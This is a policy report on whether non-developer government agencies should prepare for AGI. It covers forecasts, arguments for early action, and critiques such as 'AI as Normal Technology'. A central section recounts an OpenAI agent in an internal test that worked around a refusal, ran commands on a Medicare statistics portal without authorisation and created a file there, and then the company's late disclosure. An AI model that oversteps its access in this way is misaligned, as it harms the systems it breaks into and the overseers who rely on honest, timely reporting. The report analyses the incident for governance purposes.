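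Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. An agency can reasonably treat the acceleration as probably real, but it has little basis for predicting how long the acceleration will last.

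### Why the forecasts disagree

METR's study alarmed people who already feared rapid progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said it now seemed that an "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at increasing speed. Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them a few years from now.

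In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi is slightly less certain than Kokotajlo's group. The table shows both forecasts alongside those that Sarma and colleagues collected.

| Forecaster | Event | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | At least an even chance in 2027, by thezvi's account |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
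| Some leaders of frontier developers and other forecasters | AGI | One to four years from early 2026 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

These forecasts differ in what they predict and what they assume. A company could automate its AI research long before machines do every job, because doing every job requires robots, investment and employers willing to switch. And thezvi would be surprised to see nothing close to automated AI research by the end of 2028, but only if nobody slows development.

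The survey's age also matters, because the researchers answered before any of the models described above existed. Their views were already changing quickly. Since a survey one year earlier, the median forecast had moved 13 years closer for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years closer for full automation. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for systems that meet set thresholds of ability has fallen from 50 years to five, even for questions that include robotics. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the fact that forecasts made with different methods all moved in the same direction, but they warn that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

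Better definitions would not settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Such people disagree about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it helps to build its successors. METR's results on judgment are relevant to the first question, and its work at Anthropic is relevant to the third.

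Forecasters of AGI also have no track record, since none of their main predictions has come due. Some intermediate ones can be checked. In 2025 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds this more than 100 times too long for real research tasks, though the group has since revised its forecasts. An error of that size is about seven doublings, so if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would make up the difference in a little over two years. Naam thinks real-world progress is much slower than that.

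### What this means for a plan that lasts several years

An agency that adopts a five-year plan in 2027 will still be using it in 2031. By then the shortest forecasts in the table will have proved right or wrong, but the surveyed researchers' median date for full automation will still be 85 years away.

It is probably no longer early for software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. If an agency is writing rules for coding agents today, its staff and suppliers may already use them, as NASA's engineers did when they planned the Mars drives. The agency may have several years before AI matches people at work that depends on judgment, though METR's results show only what models can do now. It may have decades before machines can replace nearly all human labour. A tax authority and a labour ministry could therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same evidence about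 whether it is still early.

Agencies also tend to learn about new abilities late. Anthropic had not released the models behind its speed-up, three of which it finished training between July and October 2026. An agency that judged progress only by products on sale would have missed them. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI develops as quickly as the shorter forecasts imply. Rachel Steratore, a RAND researcher who worked on that study, says that now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

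## Why should agencies act before human-level AI exists?

Most people who want agencies to prepare for AGI now argue that a government that waits until AGI clearly exists will have fewer ways to influence it, whether that happens in 2027 or 2047. Their case therefore does not depend on the shortest forecasts being right. Some of their arguments apply to any new technology, while others apply specifically to agencies that use, buy or regulate AI without building it.

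### Acting while a technology can still change

The best-known argument comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, uses it to argue for early preparation for AI that might have feelings, and the same reasoning extends to AGI:

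1. Governments can steer AI more cheaply before people come to depend on it.
2. Good evidence about the effects of AGI will arrive only after people depend on it.
3. An agency that waits for good evidence will therefore act when steering is hardest.
4. So it should act earlier, on weaker evidence.

This conclusion uses only half of the dilemma, because Collingridge also held that people know too little at the early stage to act well. An agency that writes rules for AGI today could easily write the wrong ones. NASA's advice to build ethics into AI early ran into this problem, because nobody could say which ethics to build in. Collingridge's own answer was to keep technologies easy to correct instead of trying to forecast their effects. For an agency, that could mean keeping enough trained staff to process claims by hand, or signing contracts that let it change suppliers. The dilemma supports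 steps like these much better than detailed rules for systems that do not exist yet.

The first premise is also weaker for agencies that don't build AI, since they have little power to steer the technology at any stage. But they control how much they come to depend on it.

The political scientist David Guston's idea of anticipatory governance responds to the same problem. Rost summarises it as a society's capacity to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Forecasts of AGI are unreliable, but an agency can still practise for several possible futures. The argument is that because practice takes time, the agency should begin before it knows which future it faces. Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, whose work on responsible innovation Rost also uses, describe four things to practise: anticipating effects, questioning one's own assumptions, involving the people a technology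 affects, and changing course in response.

But an agency can easily claim to have this capacity. It can write scenarios for years without changing anything it does, and NASA's call for follow-on work on AGI appears to have produced no publication. Changing course is one of the four elements, so an exercise that never alters a budget, a contract or a procedure fails by the theory's own standard. Officials should therefore decide beforehand what an exercise could change.

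Politicians often say that law lags behind technology. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said in November 2026 that the law "needs to get ahead of" a fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Parliaments usually legislate after they see a problem, and passing a law takes years, while AI changes within months. The law in force will therefore tend to suit older systems, so agencies need norms and plans of their own to cover the gap.

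Albanese was responding to a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on its own) broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The law did lag in one respect, since it let OpenAI and Anthropic choose whether to tell the government about such breaches, as both companies acknowledged to parliament.

Existing law may already have covered the break-in itself. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The federal police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. So some of what people call lag may be a failure to use existing law. Without waiting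 for parliament, an agency's lawyers can start working out who would be responsible if an AI agent did something that would be a crime for a person.

### What is particular to agencies that don't build AI

Four further arguments concern non-developer agencies specifically.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Field knowledge | The harm AI can do depends on where people use it. Agencies know their own fields better than developers do. | Agencies should help write the norms for their fields. |
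| Independence | Developers earn money from releasing models. Most agencies have no product to sell. | Agencies should help judge whether a model is safe enough. |
| Exposure | Agencies will use AI, buy it or become its targets, whatever they decide about AGI. | They should prepare for more capable AI. |
| Slow preparation | Hiring, contracts and new legal powers take years. A dangerous system may give less warning than that. | Agencies should start before the warning comes. |

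The argument that agencies should act because they know their fields is easiest to accept for narrow uses of AI. In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Greg Sadler says nobody disputes that Australia's medicines regulator is best placed to manage AI in medical devices, and its aviation regulator to manage AI in aircraft. Sadler was the lead author of a survey of 64 experts in AI and public policy.

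But the survey's main finding was that no regulator was dealing with general-purpose AI. The experts' top priority was to stop models from giving people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Forty-two percent of those surveyed thought such capabilities could kill more than 1,000 Australians a year or cost over $20 billion. These risks don't belong to any one field. Sadler adds that businesses that use AI cannot fix a flaw inside a model, and compares making them responsible for it to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* assigns responsibility for unlikely but catastrophic risks to the national security community.

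Sector agencies would still have knowledge that a central body lacks, such as which hospital systems can safely fail for an hour. They can supply it without each writing its own policy on AGI.

Many calls for outside testing rest on the independence argument. Casar made a similar argument when he objected to companies judging their own tolerance for risk. A company that has spent heavily on a model has reason to release it and to keep quiet when it misbehaves. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers or users did not intend.

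But governments have commercial interests too. Australia's wants AI companies to train models in the country, partly because it expects this to bring more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute that will assess models for the planned Australian regulator is part of the department responsible for industry. A health insurer or a space agency is less likely to have such interests, unless it relies on one supplier's model. So only some agencies have the advantage of having nothing to sell, and even they aren't necessarily competent to test a model.

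In May 2026, about three weeks before the Medicare breach, Australia's Department of Home Affairs warned all federal agencies that the most advanced AI models increase the danger from old systems and known weaknesses. The warning appeared in a Protective Security Policy Framework notice, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*. An agency that accepts it has reason to help set norms as well as protect its own systems, because some protection depends on how other people behave. For example, an agency cannot investigate a break-in that it has not noticed and that nobody has reported to it, as happened at Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

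### The Services Australia breach

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures.

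When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Canberra time) | What happened |
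|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in California) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after searching past tests and training runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the weakness is real |
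| 15 September | They confirm that it is |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The public learns of it |

OpenAI first notified the government by email, 83 days after the breach. It had taken 54 days to record what had happened and another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. HeadTopics reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

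The government was responsible for the remaining nine days. In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office reported that Services Australia had set no time limits for assessing cyber incidents, escalating them, or reporting them to others. The agency also had no documented approach to assessing threats and weaknesses, and its registers of critical systems were incomplete. It agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it, including one to set deadlines for reporting, and had about two years to act on the findings.

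Services Australia could have had several things ready without any special knowledge of AI:

- A rule that staff assess any report from an AI company on the day it arrives and tell a named senior official. Ministers might then have known about a week earlier.
- A direct contact for AI companies, so that OpenAI did not have to use a public inbox. OpenAI also had to choose to use the contact, of course.
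- An up-to-date list of old systems open to the internet, with a date for replacing each one. The portal was a dated system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to move to the government's newer platform, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.
- An alarm for unexpected commands on public websites, since the agency had not detected the breach itself.

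The first two would have shortened the delay once OpenAI decided to write. The others might have prevented the breach or revealed it in June, when the government could have investigated without relying on the company's account.

### Was this just ordinary cybersecurity?

None of these measures mentions AGI, and one could reasonably see the whole affair as a matter of cybersecurity and late notice. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explains that OpenAI's staff wanted to contact the agency's technical staff because they saw it as "a technical situation". Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A human hacker could presumably have used the same opening.

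The government's May notice also supports this view. In it, the government told agencies to install security updates and follow existing guidance, and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An annex advised them to replace or isolate old technology, as Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* notes. Services Australia's portal was this kind of system.

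Two features of the breach were less ordinary. The first is that nobody was trying to break in. The agent had an innocent task, was refused, and worked around the refusal. Security planning often starts with who might attack and why, and that would not have pointed to a company researching medical spending. Fear of prosecution won't deter a program, though it may make the company that runs it more careful.

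OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of its own test and training runs, which no victim could have done. By October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review of possible incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An agency facing an intruder of this kind depends on the developer to look for incidents and report them, so it has an interest in reporting norms even if its own defences are good.

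These features come from AI agents acting on their own, and they would matter even if models never improved again. The breach is therefore strong evidence for better security and a duty to report, but not evidence of when AGI will arrive. It bears on AGI indirectly, because a more capable agent could probably find openings that this one would have missed and hide its activity better. An agency that can't detect an unsophisticated intrusion by today's AI is not ready for an AGI that makes the same kind of mistake.

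### Staff, contracts and legal powers take time

The May notice came too late to help much, because agencies could hardly replace their old systems in three weeks. This problem underlies the last argument in the table, that an agency must start early because of its lead time, the time between deciding to prepare and being ready.

Laws take especially long. Australia's government commissioned a review within days of announcing the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November, including mandatory reporting by AI companies. That was fast, but the government does not plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027, so a duty to report will probably take effect a year or more after the breach that prompted it.

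Services Australia had faced a similar problem before. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency conceded in its plans that it had no legal power to make other organisations tell it when they lost data involving its customers' credentials. Federal auditors recommended arrangements for timely notice. Those breaches involved stolen data such as Medicare numbers, which the OpenAI agent did not take, but in those cases and this one the agency needed information that outsiders could withhold.

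Agencies can't carry out a legal duty without people to do the work. Services Australia already has 30 days to assess whether a possible data breach is serious enough to report. Between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27 percent of confirmed breaches in the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people to test AI models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know they were capable. Those people will be hard to hire quickly because AI companies want them too.

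The main objection to starting early is that preparations go out of date. Specialists hired in 2021 to study image recognition would have needed retraining to deal with chatbots, and a contract written for chatbots may not cover agents. Norms can also change much faster than laws. By October 2026 OpenAI was watching its training runs in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC reports.

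But OpenAI changed its practice only after a public scandal, and it could change back. Agencies can also choose preparations that won't quickly become outdated. Skill in investigating computer incidents will remain useful whatever the next model can do, and a contract can require notice of any unauthorised access without naming a technology. Hiring early for a particular kind of AI is much riskier.

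### How AGI could change agencies themselves

So far this report has described agencies as regulators, customers or victims. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could also change what an agency is. They define AGI as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a public strong enough to restrain it. AGI could upset that balance by giving the state far greater powers of surveillance and control, or by strengthening private groups until the state can no longer govern them and loses its legitimacy. They identify three ways this could happen.

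The first change is the automation of decisions that officials now make by judgment, such as whether someone had a good excuse for filing a claim late. An official can notice an unusual case or refuse an unlawful order. The second is in how agencies are organised, from many people who each decide some cases to one system that decides them all. A mistake in that system could affect everyone, rather than only one clerk's cases. The third is in how the public influences government. If AI can write thousands of convincing responses to a consultation, for example, officials will find it harder to learn what people think.

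Bullock and colleagues argue that human judgment inside agencies and pressure from outside both restrain the state, and that AGI could weaken both. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff can't easily bring human judgment back. By this reasoning, agencies should choose which decisions to leave to people before they automate. Bullock and colleagues recommend combining AI with meaningful human oversight, along with technology that protects privacy and rules that can adapt.

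Agencies may adopt AI slowly, which would make some risks from AGI less urgent, but not all of them. Bullock and colleagues themselves describe a tax department that used a fraud detection system. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the system flagged did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for responding. An agency like that won't quickly hand its powers to AGI, but its slowness doesn't stop private groups from using AGI against the state or outgrowing it. Slow adoption also isn't necessarily careful, since an agency under pressure to cut costs could automate before it has planned for oversight.

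The argument is theoretical and depends on AI that may not exist for a long time. But it suits agencies that do not build AI unusually well, because they have authority over their own decisions even though they lack it over AI developers. NASA, for example, can decide which of its decisions a person must make.

### Preparing for machines that might feel

A few philosophers want governments to prepare for AI that is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. Jonathan Birch argues that governments should act once science shows a realistic possibility of sentience, without waiting for proof. Rost presents the case that governments should start building institutions now to deal with claims that an AI is sentient, because creating beings that suffer would be a serious wrong, science may not settle for a long time whether a given system suffers, and the institutions take time to build.

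Experts disagree about how realistic the possibility of conscious AI is. A team led by Patrick Butlin compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness, though it thought future systems might qualify. Simon Goldstein and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that language agents may already meet the conditions of one of those theories. In a survey of 67 specialists, the median estimate was a 20 percent chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2030.

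An agency may object that it has no test for sentience and already has people to look after. Birch's supporters can point to Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, a standing body under a 2022 law that examines how policy affects animals without first requiring proof that they are sentient. A similar committee for AI would cost little, although it would lack the biological evidence available for animals.

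Rost's index is meant to measure how ready 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) are for such claims. Language models used a written guide to score each one from 0 to 100 in six categories, and reviewers then corrected the scores over several rounds. The overall score is a weighted average of the six category scores.

| Category | Weight | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Research on consciousness | 15% | 50 |
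| Ability of institutions to adapt | 15% | 50 |
| Law and policy | 20% | 38 |
| Public discussion | 15% | 24 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | 20 |
| Readiness of professions such as law and medicine | 20% | 17 |

The United Kingdom scored highest with 49 points, followed by the European Union with about 47 and the United States with 45. The average was 33, and none reached the 60 points needed to count as "moderately prepared". Changing the weights hardly affected the ranking, but scoring the same place repeatedly could produce very different results. The Netherlands' score, for example, ranged from 30 to 50.

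Rost calls the index preliminary and plans independent scoring by several people. The paper also has some errors. It describes professional readiness as the weakest category everywhere, but the Netherlands scored lower on institutional engagement (8) than on professional readiness (18). It also places the United States in the "partially prepared" group in every round of scoring, but the country scored 38.5 in one round, below the group's minimum of 40.

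More seriously, some scores have little to do with sentience. Mexico scored highest for law and policy because its legislators had proposed several bills on AI in general. China scored well for institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees, but these mostly deal with security and social stability. The index is therefore weak evidence about which country is most ready. The low scores for professional readiness are more believable, since even Germany, which scored highest, received only 30. If staff at a benefits office came to believe that their chatbot was suffering, they would probably have nobody to ask for advice.

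## Why should agencies wait, or leave the matter to others?

Some critics of early action think nobody knows enough about AGI yet to set good norms for it. Others accept that someone should set them, but doubt that it should be a space agency or a benefits office. Waiting makes sense if the problem is a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't help if the agency is the wrong one for the task, because its role will be the same when AGI arrives.

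### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make probably the best-known case against planning for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies.

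Their argument first separates several things that people often call "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, such as language models, and companies turn these methods into products. People start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. A sudden improvement in a model does not make a hospital or a court reorganise any faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric power did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They also note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They collected about 50 cases in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely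 to reoffend, and most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Safety is one reason for the delay. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help in detecting infections that doctors had not yet noticed.

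On this view, AGI is a poor basis for planning. If it means a system that can do all economically valuable work, what counts as AGI keeps changing, because people shift to other tasks once machines make the old ones cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They doubt that intelligence lies on a single scale, and they think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. An agency that agreed would pay less attention to a system's intelligence and more to what it has permission to do.

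"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero, much as new observations in 2025 settled whether the asteroid YR4 might hit the Earth in 2032. The paper is more concerned with lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. It leaves out military AI, so its analysis is less useful to a defence department than to a tax office.

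The Medicare breach seems to weaken one step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. But OpenAI's agent was still in an internal test, and nobody had trusted it with much, yet it affected Services Australia, which had not adopted it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend strengthening the systems that AI might attack, which Services Australia had failed to do.

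Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified the limits of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. The American economy had behaved much as they predicted, with unemployment below five percent. But they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. Slow adoption is therefore a fair reason for a labour ministry to take its time, but a poor one for an agency whose old computers are connected to the internet.

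Narayanan and Kapoor do support a good deal of preparation. They call their approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups and describe those in three of the groups as "no regret", or worth taking however AI develops.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Would it help if superintelligence came? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
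| Building knowledge and skill | Technical experts in government, research on risks, transparency rules for developers | Yes |
| Detecting and limiting harm | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Openly released models, several competing regulators | It might make the system harder to control |

They advise governments to pursue the measures in the last row cautiously and to be ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it. They think such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that these policies leave society exposed if they fail.

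They even favour setting some norms early. They compare cars, whose makers took decades to accept responsibility for safety, with social media, and conclude that people should identify ethical problems and develop standards as early as possible. So an agency that accepted the whole essay would still hire technical staff, report incidents and write standards for the AI it uses, but it would probably not spend time on how to live alongside a superintelligence. A review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, points out that the essay also gives no reason to delay laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

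### Rules for the wrong kind of system

Anyone who writes a rule has to sort things into categories, and early categories are often wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a rule that labels all AI in benefits decisions "high-risk". It would cover both a program that rejects claims and one that turns a scanned letter into text. Another rule might distinguish only between decisions that are fully automated and those that are not. An agency that had found a good way to supervise a system without checking every decision would face the same paperwork as one that did not supervise it at all.

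The danger of writing rules too early is greater with AGI, because nobody knows how it will be built, who will run it or whether it will be one system or many. A rule written for a single machine in a guarded building could be useless against thousands of small programs that work together. Companies then spend money to comply with the rule and officials build careers around enforcing it, so it may survive long after people see the mistake.

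Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, agrees that governments often pass laws before they understand a technology. But in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he concludes that they should use soft law in the meantime, since they can try it and drop what doesn't work. Soft law suits most agencies that do not build AI, which can rarely write binding rules for developers anyway.

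Soft law can also remain in place after it stops being useful, usually through neglect, as NASA's 2021 framework shows. Setting a date on which the text lapses unless someone renews it would be an easy precaution.

A related complaint is that agencies can't regulate something nobody can define. At least eight definitions of AGI are in use, so a company could reasonably deny that its model met whichever one an agency chose. Using a test instead of a definition doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance that AI would reach it by 2040, but passing exams is weak evidence that a system can replace a professional. An agency that tied its emergency plan to that question would start the plan at the wrong time.

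The difficulty of defining AGI is a very strong objection to any rule that takes effect when "AGI" arrives, but a much weaker one to rules about things officials can observe. Services Australia does not need a definition of AGI to ask companies to report break-ins. Planners need a definition even less, because they can write one scenario in which AI does most office work and another in which it doesn't.

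### Attention to present harms

When NASA explained its change of terms in 2024, FedScoop noted that some researchers and campaigners feared talk of AGI would distract people from more immediate risks such as bias, loss of privacy and poor cybersecurity. Agencies have limited staff, and senior officials can take a serious interest in only a few subjects at once, so AGI could draw attention away from less exciting work such as clearing backlogs.

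An agency that is already behind can reasonably fear that planning for superintelligence will distract it from present work. A committee on superintelligence would have done little to help Services Australia process data breaches on time. But the agency's most useful preparations for advanced AI, such as replacing old systems, would have served the public anyway. NASA spent little effort on its short appendix, and nobody has suggested that it delayed work on bias.

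Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a sensible way to divide the effort. Governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, for example, and if worry about AI persuades them to spend more, that would be good. But they should not relabel an old risk as an AI risk and then fund only measures aimed at AI. By that standard, an agency should be suspicious of any proposal that would be useless if AGI never came.

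### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued for years for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that governments should deal with harms when they appear. Its supporters worry that early rules do harm that is hard to see. Someone hurt by a model can complain, but no one can identify the people who would have used a product that a company decided not to build.

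In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) suggested to a House working group that a "learning period" without new AI regulation would guard against premature rules. A month later, in *Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he told a House subcommittee that American companies risked being caught between "overzealous European regulation" and too many state and local requirements. He also sees a risk from abroad, and said in testimony about the Chinese company DeepSeek that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up in AI (Thierer, 2025).

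Some Democrats share the concern about China. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), argues that regulation will not stop the development of AI and that slowing American innovation would leave China to write the rules. He still wants Congress to deal with job losses. His argument is mainly about slowing developers down, which a benefits office could not do.

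The history of encryption supports Thierer. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history to warn against treating every powerful technology as an emergency.

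But rules sometimes help a technology spread. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that the legal status of small drones in the United States was uncertain until the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016, and that the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. A law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online commerce. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo has been both the most cautious and the most successful, while Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence after safety failures. These examples, like the encryption case, were hand-picked, so they show only that early rules can either help or hinder a technology's spread.

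Permissionless innovation works best when people notice harm soon after it happens and can trace it to its cause. Nobody, including OpenAI, noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. If nobody has to report such events, a moratorium meant as a learning period could end with officials knowing little more than they did at the start. So even by Thierer's principles, an agency has good reason to install alarms, keep records and ask its suppliers to report incidents.

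*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), goes further and treats resilience and risk management as part of competing in AI, arguing that a country needs to sustain its effort as well as start fast. This argument is easier to accept for measures such as backup systems than for a long approval process.

Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over many customers, while a small one may have to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if most services depend on a few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

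Non-developer agencies seldom license anyone to build AI, but their contract requirements can favor large companies just as licensing can. If NASA asked every supplier to prove how its model behaves when it can copy itself, OpenAI could probably do so more easily than a start-up. NASA could reduce that advantage by paying for the test or by accepting another agency's existing result.

### Do agencies know enough?

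An official who has never trained a model and cannot see inside one seems a poor choice to write norms for superintelligence. The evidence that governments lack AI expertise is fairly good, though it has become more mixed.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, reports that private job listings in the United States were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI, and that the gap was growing. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies had little experience even as buyers. Vaintrob attributes the lag to scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also have little incentive to adopt new tools, since they may suffer if a tool fails and gain little if it works.

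Newer figures show that public employees have nearly caught up in everyday use. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a survey by the polling company Gallup from the last quarter of 2025:

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |

In the spring of 2023, only 17 percent of public employees had used AI. AI roles made up 2.7 percent of public-sector job postings worldwide in 2025, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026).

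None of this contradicts Vaintrob on the main point. Gallup asked about the public sector in general, whereas the study was about the federal government, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how to test one. Job postings also don't show how many people were hired. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, found support for the view that the federal government struggles to attract and keep technical staff, but little evidence about why or what would help. So the gap in use has narrowed a lot, but the gap in deeper expertise probably remains.

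Access is a harder problem than skill. Vaintrob counts early use of the newest models among the lasting advantages of technology companies. Even METR's specialists could not publish most of their best evidence from Anthropic, and a pensions agency is unlikely to be given access at all. But the agency doesn't need that kind of access to test how a model handles its pension claims before putting it to work, and it can recognize a wrong answer better than the developer can.

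Unlike those who want agencies to stay out, Vaintrob thinks a lack of expertise is a reason to begin, because expertise takes time to build. If an agency waits, a crisis or a new political priority may push it to adopt AI in a hurry, with less testing and little ability to question a supplier's claims. Going too fast is also dangerous, because whoever controls a government's AI systems might gain influence over the government. Vaintrob therefore favours steps that help with both speed and safety, such as better technical staff and clearer purchasing rules.

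If the federal government stays weak, Vaintrob also suggests building independent auditors, or AI governance bodies in countries such as the Netherlands or the United Kingdom, and keeping teams of experts on standby whom agencies could borrow. This partly supports the case for leaving the matter to others. An agency with no AI specialists should not write technical standards for frontier models and would do better to borrow someone else's, but it still has to decide which of its own systems an AI may access.

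### Many authors, one specialist or the legislature

Even if agencies acquired the expertise, they could create confusion if each wrote its own norms. NASA alone ended up with three definitions of AI. A company that sells to twenty agencies could face twenty definitions of AGI and twenty lists of tests. Reporting would also be harder if every organisation that OpenAI had to notify wanted a different form.

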